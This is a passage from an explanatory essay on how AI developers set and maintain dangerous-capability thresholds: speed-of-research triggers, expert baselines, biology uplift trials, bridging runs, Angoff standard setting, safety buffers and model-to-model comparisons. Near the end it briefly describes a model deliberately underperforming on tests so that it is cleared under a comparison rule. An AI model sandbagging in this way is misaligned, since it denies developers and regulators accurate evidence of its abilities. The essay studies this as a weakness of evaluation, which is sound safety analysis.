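The policy also lets Anthropic declare the threshold met based on a forecast. Cotra's claim was about progress that had already happened, while Anthropic's declaration four days later rested partly on what it expected of future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic stated that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". By then Anthropic and Cotra agreed that the company had met its threshold, but they relied on different evidence.

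A forecast gives earlier warning than a measurement, but outsiders can't easily check it. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR was not allowed to publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

### The case for thresholds on speed

Anthropic has the threshold because faster AI research could make every other danger in its policy arrive sooner. A fixed cut-off shows how capable a model is today, but not how long the developer has to prepare for the next one. Suppose a company needs a year to build better protection against the theft of its models. By the time it finishes, the models it has to protect will have advanced by a year's progress at the old pace, or by two years' worth if the pace has doubled. The company needs to know how fast progress is even if no current model is dangerous.

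A speed threshold can also detect a danger that a threshold based on replacing people would miss. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic called this unlikely by default. It expected that before progress doubled, a model would need either to replace many senior researchers or to have extreme abilities in a few crucial areas. Seven months later, Anthropic declared the speed threshold met, even though it did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to replacing its researchers. METR's objection was a good one, and under a policy with only the replacement test, no threshold would have been met.

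Conversely, AI could be doing most of Anthropic's research without meeting the speed threshold, because in July the company added an exclusion for cases where overall progress isn't speeding up. Anthropic argues that if other factors keep cancelling out AI's contribution, progress may continue at its current rate. The exclusion suits a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement, but a developer still needs separate thresholds for what its models can do.

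The biggest practical weakness is delay. A baseline needs at least three model generations, and noise in the scores can hide a doubling of speed for several months. During the three and a half months in the example above, a developer progressing at double speed would make as much progress as it used to make in seven. In its first securities filing, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. It then amended the filing to add that this had already occurred.

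A developer can reduce the delay by deciding in advance how to treat an uncertain result. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would have required action if the developer had promised to act unless it could rule out a doubling, but not if it had promised to act only once the whole interval was above 2. Version 3.4 contains no such rule, so Anthropic had to decide how much certainty it wanted when it already knew the approximate numbers.

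Anthropic also suggests that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. For example, a developer could begin its security projects once progress reached 1.5 times the baseline. METR's main interval is entirely at or above that level, so people would have had much less to argue about in November, although the analysis that gave 1.1 would still have raised doubt.

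## Can thresholds be anchored to people and real outcomes?

A developer could avoid some of the trouble with scales by comparing its models with people. It could set the threshold at an expert baseline, the score that specialists get on a test, so that the cut-off means "as good as a virologist" rather than "50%". It could also run an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with a model and others attempt it without one. Both methods give better evidence about harm than an arbitrary score does, but neither stays fixed, because the people in the comparison change too. A large trial can also take so long that developers have replaced the models it tested before the results are ready.

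### Matching the experts

Virologists developed and reviewed the Virology Capabilities Test's 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out an attack. In the hardest version, a test-taker must select every true statement in a list and no false ones.

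*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except colleagues and language models. The experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 uses that average as a cut-off, and Opus 4.5 scored 47.7%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% five months later.

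An expert baseline gives a reason for putting the cut-off at 22.1%, but it is still a score on one test and can drift in the same ways as any other score. It also applies only to the questions the experts answered. These were chosen to suit each expert's expertise, so no virologist scored 22.1% on the whole test. The developers of the Beam model used only the 107 questions that don't need images, and they warn against treating the results as performance on the full test.

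Human scores also depend on test conditions. A virologist with a week for each question, or with an AI model, would probably score higher than one with half an hour and no AI. If the threshold is about replacing scarce human expertise, it makes sense to test the experts without AI. But the time limit is still a choice, and changing it would move the cut-off.

The developer also has to decide which experts a model must match. Anthropic and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, test models on a biological sequence design task that 57 people from the top of the US job market have also attempted. Anthropic sets one mark at the 75th percentile of their scores and another at the best score. Mythos Preview passed the first mark but not the second, so whether it "matches experts" depends on which mark is used.

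Experts' opinions of a model vary even more. In September 2026, Anthropic asked specialists to rate how much Claude Mythos 5.1 would help with a dangerous project, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). Anthropic reports that two of the chemists gave it a 3, equivalent to a knowledgeable specialist, while another gave it a 0. With a panel this small, replacing one chemist could change the conclusion.

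A model that beats virologists on an exam might still be of little use to a beginner, who may not know what to ask or may miss wrong answers. Uplift trials test this by comparing how well people do a task with and without the model.

### Uplift on paper

Anthropic has run several trials in which PhD biologists with no background in weapons or defence write a protocol for demanding laboratory work on a known virus. The comparison group can use the internet but not AI. Graders mark each protocol against a detailed list, which includes 18 errors that would each make the procedure fail.

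In the trial of Opus 4.5, ten people with the model scored an average of 0.668, which was 1.97 times the average of the eleven people without it. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would treat an uplift above 2 as an important signal. In earlier trials, the uplift was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Groups of ten and eleven are too small to distinguish an uplift of 1.97 from one of 2. The ratio also depends on how well the comparison group does. Dividing the scores by the reported uplifts gives a comparison group average of about 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial and 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial. Anthropic attributes the comparison group's higher average in the later trial to time, because both groups had four days in that trial and two in the earlier one. If the later comparison group had scored 0.27, the uplift for Opus 4.5 would have been about 2.4. Anthropic was right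 to compare each model with the comparison group from its own trial, because extra time presumably helped the people with the model as well. But a fixed threshold of 2 is of little use unless the trial rules also stay fixed.

Anthropic's second mark was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors among people using the model. People using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8. In April 2026, twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the mark, but Anthropic had lowered it to 1.8. Anthropic explained that the trial concerned a known, published protocol, and that it now counted the trial as evidence about known weapons rather than about its higher threshold.

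There is a good case for the stricter mark. A single critical error ruins a protocol, so a plan with four still fails. Anthropic had also warned in November that the old mark was very conservative and might change. But the episode shows that comparing models with people doesn't prevent a developer from changing the mark.

In the same trial, people using Claude Opus 4.6 unexpectedly made about one more critical error on average than those using the older Opus 4.5. This is weak evidence that the newer model was less helpful, because the Opus 4.6 group had one day less to spread their 16 hours of work over. Each group also had only ten people, which makes the trial a poor way to rank similar models.

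Uplift ratios based on marks also have a problem with units, because twice the marks need not mean twice the chance of a working protocol, just as 60% on a benchmark need not mean twice the ability of 30%. Counting how many people succeed at a real task avoids this. If 20 in 100 people succeed with an AI model and 10 in 100 succeed without it, the chance of success is twice as high with the AI model, and this comparison needs no statistical model to define the unit.

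### Uplift in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, counted successes of this kind. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on tasks that use harmless materials but resemble steps in producing a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

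Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five people without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through each procedure. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

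A developer whose threshold was a doubling of success couldn't tell from this interval whether the models had reached it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

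Models from the same period appeared much more helpful in on-screen tests. Zhang and colleagues gave people without biology training eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the expert average. The best models often scored even higher on their own.

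Even a human trial can overstate uplift if the task is only a proxy for the real one. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lacked the knowledge to spot wrong answers or ask good follow-up questions, and that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The participants may also have been poor at using AI. If so, the trial understates what a more practised group could do. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

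The laboratory trial is closer to the harm than a quiz, but it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. Anthropic writes that it is unsure how uplift in a test translates into the real world, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model. Its higher threshold in late 2025 concerned state weapons programmes, and Anthropic had only a limited understanding of these attackers, partly because the relevant information is restricted.

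### Results that arrive late

In February 2026, Anthropic called a laboratory trial ambiguous, partly because models stronger than those it tested had become available. This was probably the trial by Hong and colleagues, which was published six days earlier and funded by the Frontier Model Forum.

The trial's dates support this complaint. It began on 26 June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended, so the result reflects a changing mix of models. By the time the paper appeared the following February, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

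Even a late trial result can be useful if it shows that an old model gives novices dangerous help, because the developer can then assume that a stronger successor does too, unless there is some reason to think otherwise. If the old model gave little help, the developer learns much less about the successor. Slow trials are therefore better at establishing a dangerous capability than at ruling it out, which a developer usually needs to do before releasing a new model.

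Faster trials are possible but less convincing. Anthropic's trials take days because participants only write protocols. Even these shorter trials are uncommon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a two-day trial by Anthropic on acquiring biological weapons, with groups of eight to ten people, and no such trial by the six other developers it covers.

### When the comparison group improves

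Suppose 40% of novices complete a hard task with a certain model, and this rate never changes. A developer repeats the trial three times, each time letting the comparison group use whatever other tools are generally available.

| Trial | Success without the model | Success with the model | Measured uplift | Uplift over 2023 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, with 2023 tools | 10% | 40% | 4 times | 4 times |
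| Second, with better tools | 20% | 40% | 2 times | 4 times |
| Third, with tools that include a rival AI model | 32% | 40% | 1.25 times | 4 times |

The model is as useful to an attacker in the third trial as in the first, because 40 out of 100 people who try succeed in each case. But a threshold set at a threefold uplift would cover the model only in the first trial.

The falling figure is correct, and it is useful for judging how much good one company can do by withholding its model. In the third trial, that would prevent 8 successes in 100 attempts. The comparison with 2023 gives 30 extra successes, which better indicates how dangerous the situation has become. A developer that reports only the 8 has the same problem as Amazon's threshold, which counts only what a model adds to existing tools.

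Comparison groups also change depending on who is willing to join them. METR (2026) had this problem when it repeated an experiment on experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In the first experiment, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The new experiment began that August with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also taken part in the first experiment took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers took an estimated 4% less. The intervals around both estimates include a slowdown.

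METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit of AI. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Among those who did take part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. The experiment was therefore missing many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to report how long a task had taken.

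This bias grows as AI becomes more useful, because people give up more by working without it. METR could try to reduce it by raising pay, shortening experiments or having researchers choose the tasks. It could also assign each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Programmers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more would probably refuse to join.

### Holding the comparison at 2023

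Anthropic uses its policy to try to keep the comparison fixed. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons applies if a well-funded team could use a model to do what would "otherwise" require one of a small number (perhaps hundreds) of world-leading specialists. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has access only to "the best AI models as of 2023". In its system cards, Anthropic likewise measures help with weapons against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023.

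This rule keeps the uplift at 4 in the table above. It is a much better definition than one that compares with whatever happens to be available.

Nobody can recruit a comparison group from 2023. Anthropic's trials instead use people who have today's internet but no AI. These people lack the AI models that were available in 2023, so they are weaker than the 2023 baseline and the trials overstate uplift. This probably matters little so far, because even Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, gave an uplift of only 1.32 in Anthropic's trial. However, the group can also use newer research and online advice that others may have written with AI, which leads the trials to understate uplift. This second effect will grow every year.

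Someone who joins a comparison group in 2030 may have learned biology with an AI tutor, and blocking AI during the trial won't remove what they learned. Enforcing the block is also getting harder because search engines now include AI answers. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on participants' devices and on the network, but four of the 76 people in the comparison group still reported using it occasionally.

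Some of Anthropic's recent exercises have no comparison group working without AI. In June 2026, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, spent 16 hours with Claude Mythos 5 on a plan to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Anthropic reports that the graders estimated the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September, seven of nine participants considered the task impossible without the model. Both results rely on people's opinions of how the work would have gone without AI, and METR has found that people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable.

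The exercises also compared specialists with generalists, all of whom had the model. In June, two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team, and Anthropic counted this among its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 was close to the threshold for new weapons. In September, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. This design suits a threshold about replacing scarce experts, and it doesn't require anyone to work without AI. However, five or six teams is a very small sample, and a small gap between specialists and generalists doesn't show how much either group gained from the model.

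A developer could instead run a large comparison group once and reuse its results, so that later trials need only participants who use the new model. This would stop the baseline from improving. But the results remain comparable only if the task, time limit, marking and kind of participant stay the same. Anthropic changed the time limit between its trials. Reusing old results requires the same kind of invariance as reusing an old benchmark score.

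### From one model to the next

Human comparisons are most useful for deciding where a cut-off should be. Suppose a laboratory trial finds that a model raises novices' success from 6% to 8%, and the developer judges this acceptable. The trial gives the developer evidence about harm that no benchmark could have provided. If the model also scored 45% on a relevant test, the developer can treat 45% as a score at which it has checked the model's effect on novices.

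A new model that scores 40% under the same conditions probably gives no more help, as long as the test covers the skills that limit novices. This inference requires only that the test rank models reliably. If the new model scores 57%, the trial doesn't show whether success would rise to 9% or to 30%. The developer needs another trial, or an argument about how quickly help grows with the score. Such an argument would probably be weak, because models that had raised novices above the expert average on a virology test made little measurable difference to how many completed the laboratory work.

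Anthropic already uses human evidence from one model to assess another in this way. It may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. It therefore needs another way to tell whether a new model is more capable than one it has already tested.

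## How can a fixed threshold survive a change of test?

A developer can keep a capability threshold fixed while its tests change if it works out which score on the new test represents the same ability as the old cut-off. This is fairly accurate and takes relatively little work if the developer can run both tests on models above and below the cut-off. Otherwise, the developer may have to ask experts to set the cut-off again, and the experts may disagree widely.

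### Stating what the cut-off applies to

A cut-off needs a label with the task suite version, scaffold, tools, number of attempts and token budget. "20% of tasks" might become "20% of the tasks in version 2, with one attempt per task and a limit of 50 million tokens".

The label takes minutes to write, but it is useful only if someone keeps the old test environment running. The developer also can no longer choose which conditions count after seeing the results. An expiry date would help too. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers may treat a result as valid only for a limited time, because better prompts and tools often appear soon after a model's release.

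Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a way to report results that depends less on a particular test suite. Testers sort tasks into levels of difficulty, plot a model's success rate at each level, and find the level at which success falls to a preset rate, such as 10%. A developer could set its cut-off at one of these levels and replace the tasks without moving the cut-off. METR's time horizon works similarly but measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans. Both methods require someone to show that the new tasks at each level are as hard as the old ones.

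### Running old models on the new test

Before retiring a test, a developer can do "bridging runs", which run some older models on the replacement to see how the two sets of scores correspond. Suppose the old cut-off is 50% and four models have scores on both tests.

| Model | Score on the old test | Score on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 12% |
| B | 46% | 20% |
| C | 54% | 27% |
| D | 68% | 41% |

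A model exactly at the old cut-off would rank between B and C, so it should score between 20% and 27% on the new test. This inference assumes only that both tests rank models in the same order. To pick a point within the range, such as 23.5%, the developer would also need to assume something about units.

The developer should publish this range and the error in the scores with the new cut-off. If the new test has 100 independent tasks, a score of 20% has a standard error of 4 points. A cautious developer might therefore set the new cut-off at 16%.

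AISI's cyber tasks cost about $10 per attempt on average. At that rate, four models could each make five attempts at 100 tasks for about $20,000, which is little for a company that trains frontier models. Having the right models available is harder. If the developer's best model scores only 35% on the old test, there are no results to show what score on the new test corresponds to 50% on the old one. The developer would have to extrapolate, or keep using both tests until stronger models have taken them.

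A conversion based on old models can also be wrong for new ones. Suppose the new test requires a web browser, which old models use badly. They will score lower than their hacking ability warrants, so the converted cut-off will be too low and new models will reach it early. If the new test resembles something the old models had practised, the cut-off will be too high, which is more dangerous. The developer can check for both problems by also running its newest model on the old test, unless that test is saturated or its answers have leaked.

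### Publishing two scores for each model

A developer can also publish two scores for each model, one with frozen elicitation and one with the best available, to help outsiders see why a model crossed a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 50% with the best elicitation. Last year's model scored 36% with the frozen setup and 42% with the best one, and this year's model scored 38% and 55%. The frozen scores are almost equal, so most of the 13-point rise in the best score probably comes from better elicitation. Last year's model may therefore also be above the cut-off with this year's elicitation, and customers may still be using it.

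Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if the company discovered that a released model could pass the trigger tests after all, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check whether existing uses were dangerous. Publishing two scores would make such cases easier to notice, but the developer would have to run every test twice, and competitors would learn how much its elicitation methods add.

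### Asking experts to set the cut-off again

Conversion fails if the two suites share no tasks and no suitable old models are available. Professional examiners face a similar problem whenever they write a new exam. *Enhancing Standard Setting* (2025), a guide for judges of medical exams, explains that with a fixed pass mark, competent students may fail a hard exam and incompetent ones may pass an easy one.

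Many examiners use the Angoff method instead. Each judge on a panel estimates, for every question, the probability that a borderline candidate (someone only just competent enough to pass) would answer it correctly. The organisers average the judges' estimates for each question and add up the averages to get the pass mark.

For a capability threshold, the borderline candidate would be a model that only just has the dangerous ability. Suppose a model reaches the threshold if it can enable an ordinary criminal group to carry out attacks that now require elite hackers. Three judges estimate how many of 100 borderline models would complete each of four tasks.

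| Task | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into an outdated server | 90 | 95 | 80 | 88 |
| Move from one machine to another | 60 | 80 | 45 | 62 |
| Find and use an unknown flaw | 30 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Complete a whole attack undetected | 10 | 25 | 5 | 13 |
| Expected tasks completed, out of 4 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.93 |

The cut-off is 1.93 tasks out of 4, or 48%. In a review of the method, Ricker uses the standard deviation of the judges' totals as the error in the cut-off, which here is 14 percentage points. The usual formula for the error of an average would divide this by the square root of the number of judges, giving 8 points. A model that scored 50% would be dangerous according to Judge 3, whose cut-off is 35%, but safe according to Judge 2, whose cut-off is 62.5%. If missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a safe one, the developer could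 use the lowest of the judges' cut-offs.

According to *Intra standard setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, organisers ask judges who struggle to picture a borderline student to imagine 100 of them. A borderline AI model is even harder to picture, because examiners have usually met many students who barely passed, but there may never have been a model that was barely dangerous. Models also fail simple tasks for odd reasons, so a judge can't assume that a model that can do hard tasks will also do easy ones. Imagining 100 copies of one model doesn't help much, because the copies would tend to all pass a task or all fail it.

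Assessment Strategies Inc.'s *The Angoff Method of Standard Setting* (2014) warns judges not to assume that every borderline candidate knows the answer. This mistake makes an exam's pass mark too high, so some competent people fail, and in a test for dangerous abilities it lets dangerous models stay below the cut-off. If all three judges assumed that any dangerous model would certainly complete the first two tasks, the cut-off would rise from 48% to 61%.

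A real borderline model would make the judges' work much easier, but the developer would hardly need them because it could run the new test on that model. Once such a model exists, the developer should replace the judges' estimates with the model's test results.

A change of judges can also move the cut-off. If a new panel sets a higher one, the new tasks may be easier or the panel may be more lenient. The developer can check by having the new panel rate some of the old tasks. If its ratings for those are 12 points higher than the old panel's, the higher cut-off is probably due at least partly to the judges. These extra ratings add time to an already slow process. Ten judges who spend five minutes on each of 100 tasks need about 83 hours in total.

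### How far below the danger level?

Developers set the cut-off below the level that worries them, because cut-offs contain errors and models improve between tests. The gap is called a safety buffer.

In the first version of its framework, published in 2024, Google planned to repeat its "early warning evaluations" after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It aimed to design tests that a model would pass before coming within a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the dangerous level. The buffer was only guaranteed to be as large as the interval between tests, so a model that narrowly failed one round could reach the dangerous level by the next.

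Anthropic's 2023 policy left a larger margin. It set a sixfold buffer in effective compute and called for a test after every fourfold increase, so a model that narrowly missed the trigger at one test would have about two thirds of a dangerous model's effective compute by the next.

To use such a buffer, a developer must convert effective compute into test scores. Suppose each sixfold increase in effective compute raises a model's log-odds of success by 1. The table shows where the trigger would have to be for a sixfold buffer, and how much compute a ten-percentage-point buffer represents.

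| Score at the dangerous level | Trigger for a sixfold buffer | Size of a ten-point buffer in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 2.1 times |
| 90% | 77% | 4.3 times |
| 98% | 95% | 30 times |

If the dangerous level is 60%, a ten-point buffer is too small for a developer that tests after every fourfold increase in compute. A model that scores just under the 50% trigger could reach 68% by the next test. The triggers in the table also depend on how much compute is assumed to raise scores. If a sixfold increase adds 2 to the log-odds instead of 1, the trigger in the first row falls from 36% to 17%. The assumption does not affect whether a model is currently below the dangerous level, as one that scores 55% is.

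Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 and asked instead for informal estimates of how later training and research would change the results. Under version 2.2 of its policy, a model still had to be "sufficiently far" below a threshold, to leave headroom in case someone stole the model and improved it in the following months. The requirement is still about distance, but it has no unit, so an outsider can't tell how much distance is enough.

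A developer that isn't sure its buffer is large enough can test more often. If it tested after every doubling of effective compute, the ten-point buffer in the first row would be just large enough. Version 2.2 let the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase when a model was just below a threshold. Google later allowed itself to test more often or move the alert threshold if faster progress made the buffer inadequate.

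However, frequent testing can make the tests worse. Anthropic originally tested every three months for improvements from fine-tuning and tools, but switched to every six months because teams had too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. Wide buffers also cause more false alarms, which can delay training. Under the 2023 policy, if a model passed the trigger before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training to investigate. If the alarm was false, the company would have to build new tests and update the policy before resuming.

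### Replacing the fixed test with a reviewed argument

A developer can avoid converting cut-offs by replacing fixed tests with a written argument that the risk from its models is acceptable, which reviewers then judge. This is roughly the approach Anthropic has moved towards since 2024. The argument can use the best evidence available at the time, including laboratory trials and staff surveys. It can also separate questions that a cut-off combines. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, for example, it judged the level of risk separately from whether the models had crossed the threshold.

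The main loss from replacing a fixed cut-off with an argument is predictability. Staff, competitors and regulators no longer know in advance which result will lead to stronger safeguards, and have to wait for the developer to write the argument and for reviewers to respond. METR published its review almost four months after 15 July, the date of the models it covered.

Under its current policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report. It gives them a nearly unredacted version, and a reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic calls the process an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it. Other readers may still have to trust the reviewer, as they did with METR's heavily redacted assessment.

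Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, criticised the evidence in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released while version 2.2 was in force. Greenblatt basically agreed that the model was below the thresholds, but he would have been much less sure based on the system card alone. Much of his confidence came from other evidence, such as METR's time horizons, and from assuming that Opus 4.5 was not a big jump from earlier models.

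Greenblatt's main complaint was that most of the tests for autonomy and hacking were saturated. On autonomy, Anthropic relied on a staff survey that it had not fully specified. Anthropic would count the model as below the threshold if most respondents thought the model couldn't do a junior researcher's job and made them less than three times as productive. Greenblatt objected that even if only a quarter thought the model could do the job, that would be considerable evidence that it might be over the threshold. On hacking, the system card gave neither a cut-off nor an argument for its final judgement. On biology, the conclusion depended mostly on the uplift trial, whose result was very close to Anthropic's mark.

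A fixed cut-off would have answered Greenblatt's complaint about hacking, but not his complaint about the survey, because Anthropic already had a cut-off there and he thought it was in the wrong place. He wanted research tasks that take a person a week or two, the exact survey questions, a lower bar for concern in the survey, and third-party review of the biology results. He would also have accepted Anthropic openly admitting that it was making its best guess and no longer offering much assurance. He blamed the weak evidence partly on Anthropic and partly on the difficulty of the problem, and thought Anthropic was probably still doing better than other companies.

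A developer could make its arguments more predictable by announcing beforehand which results would defeat them. For example, before the survey, Anthropic could have promised to treat Opus 4.5 as over the threshold if a quarter of respondents thought it could do a junior researcher's job. This fixed cut-off would apply to only one survey of one model, so it wouldn't need converting when the test changed.

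## Could a framework rest only on comparisons between models?

A developer that doubts its cut-offs can ask the easier question of whether a new model is any more capable than one it has already judged safe to release. Several frameworks use comparisons like this to decide how much testing or documentation a model needs. A developer can clear many models this way without a lasting scale, especially smaller versions and minor updates. But if a model is stronger than everything before it, someone has to judge how much risk is acceptable, which can't be determined by comparing models.

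### Comparisons already in force

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. For models that it uses only internally, it compares risks rather than capabilities, and must publish within 30 days of deciding that a model's risks could significantly exceed those of every model it has analysed. The policy doesn't define "significantly". Misjudging a public model does limited damage, because Anthropic also reports on all its public models every three to six months.

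Version 2.2 was more precise. Anthropic ran a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. "Notably more capable" meant at least a fourfold increase in effective compute on tests in risky domains, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. If a model fell below that standard, the policy required no further testing, though the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order it.

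The fourfold rule needed a unit, but another rule in the same version needed only a ranking. If Anthropic had a model that required stronger security than was ready, it would not train another model of "comparable or greater capabilities". It defined this as 1x or more in effective compute, so any measure that ranks models correctly would have given the same answer.

The EU's code of practice comes closest to a rule based purely on order. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. For each type of risk, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on three conditions:

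- the developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm;
- the new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's;
- the developer knows of no other difference, for instance in architecture or safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

The developer then gets exemptions that reduce outside scrutiny more than they reduce its own work. It doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model.

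A reference model must normally have completed the full risk assessment and been found to pose acceptable risks. Models already on the market when the EU published the chapter in July 2025 can also qualify if there are no reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. This is a weaker basis for clearance because those models may never have been assessed to the same standard. The developer must also know the reference model well, so in practice it can use only its own models and those whose parameters and other details it can inspect.

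Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI rely on its assessment of one model when it makes smaller, fine-tuned or compressed versions of that model. If OpenAI has determined that the original does not reach a "High" threshold, these versions ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have rules that compare them with their competitors. These rules concern how much one company can change the total risk, not whether a new model is as safe as one the company has cleared.

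### A framework that uses only order

A developer could try to build a whole framework out of comparisons with cleared models. It might have four steps:

1. Choose a reference model that the developer has fully assessed and cleared for release with a particular set of safeguards.
2. For each danger, run the new model and the reference side by side on every relevant test.
3. If the new model scores no higher than the reference on any test, release it with the same safeguards. It inherits the clearance.
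4. Otherwise, assess the new model afresh. If it is cleared, it can become a reference too.

The table below applies this rule to two new models and three biology tests.

| Test | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 50% | 46% | 57% |
| Writing protocols | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| Designing sequences | 30% | 21% | 27% |

Model A inherits the clearance. Model B needs a fresh assessment because it did better on the virology questions.

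Like a fixed cut-off, this rule needs only an ordinal scale. The developer could even rescale each test differently, because the rule doesn't require adding scores from different tests.

The scale doesn't have to stay the same from year to year either. If the developer replaces the virology test next year, it can run both models on the new test, without working out which score on it corresponds to 50% on the old one. Measurement invariance only has to hold between these two models, on the tests given to both.

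The developer has to rerun the reference model under the same conditions as the new model instead of relying on recorded scores, because a larger token budget or a better scaffold can raise the reference model's score too.

The rerun may also cast doubt on the reference model's clearance. Suppose the developer cleared that model because it scored 45%, but it now scores 60%. A new model that scores 52% is no more capable than the reference, but the reference may be more dangerous than the developer thought. The developer should therefore check that the old clearance still holds before extending it to the new model.

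Anything that hides the new model's ability is especially dangerous under this rule, because the model is cleared if it scores low. If a model deliberately underperforms, for example, OpenAI plans either to find an elicitation method that overcomes this or to use a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. In a comparison between models, a cautious developer would apply the upper bound to the new model but not to the reference model.

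Saturated tests have a similar effect, because the rule counts a tie near the maximum in the new model's favour. The EU's rule is vulnerable to this because lightweight benchmarks are probably among the first to saturate. A developer can reduce the problem by counting a test only if the reference model scores well below the maximum.

Equally capable models can differ in price, safeguards and availability, so even a fair comparison of ability doesn't fully measure their relative risk. A complete rule also needs something like the EU's other two conditions, which depend on the developer's judgement rather than on scores.

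### Drift through small steps

Applied literally, the rule would rarely clear a model exactly as capable as the reference. Scores vary randomly, so an equally capable model has about an even chance of scoring higher on any one test. If the tests are independent and ties are rare, the rule would clear that model about one time in eight with three tests and about one time in a thousand with ten.

Developers therefore need some tolerance. The EU's rule allows differences within "a negligible margin of error" and minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. But it also calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover uncertainty, so the new model has to score clearly lower than the model it is compared with.

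A safety margin can be large. With 100 independent tasks and scores near 50%, the reference model would have to score about 12 percentage points higher than the new model for the developer to be 95% confident that the new model is not stronger. With 1,000 tasks, about 4 points would be enough. The margins shrink if both models tend to fail the same tasks and the developer compares their results task by task.

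A fixed tolerance of 3 points requires equal units, as does a safety buffer in benchmark points, but a margin based on statistical confidence doesn't.

Small tolerances can also add up. In the table below, each release scores 3 points higher than the one before.

| Release | Score | Rise over the previous release | Rise over the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 40% | – | – |
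| 1st | 43% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 2nd | 46% | 3 points | 6 points |
| 5th | 55% | 3 points | 15 points |
| 10th | 70% | 3 points | 30 points |

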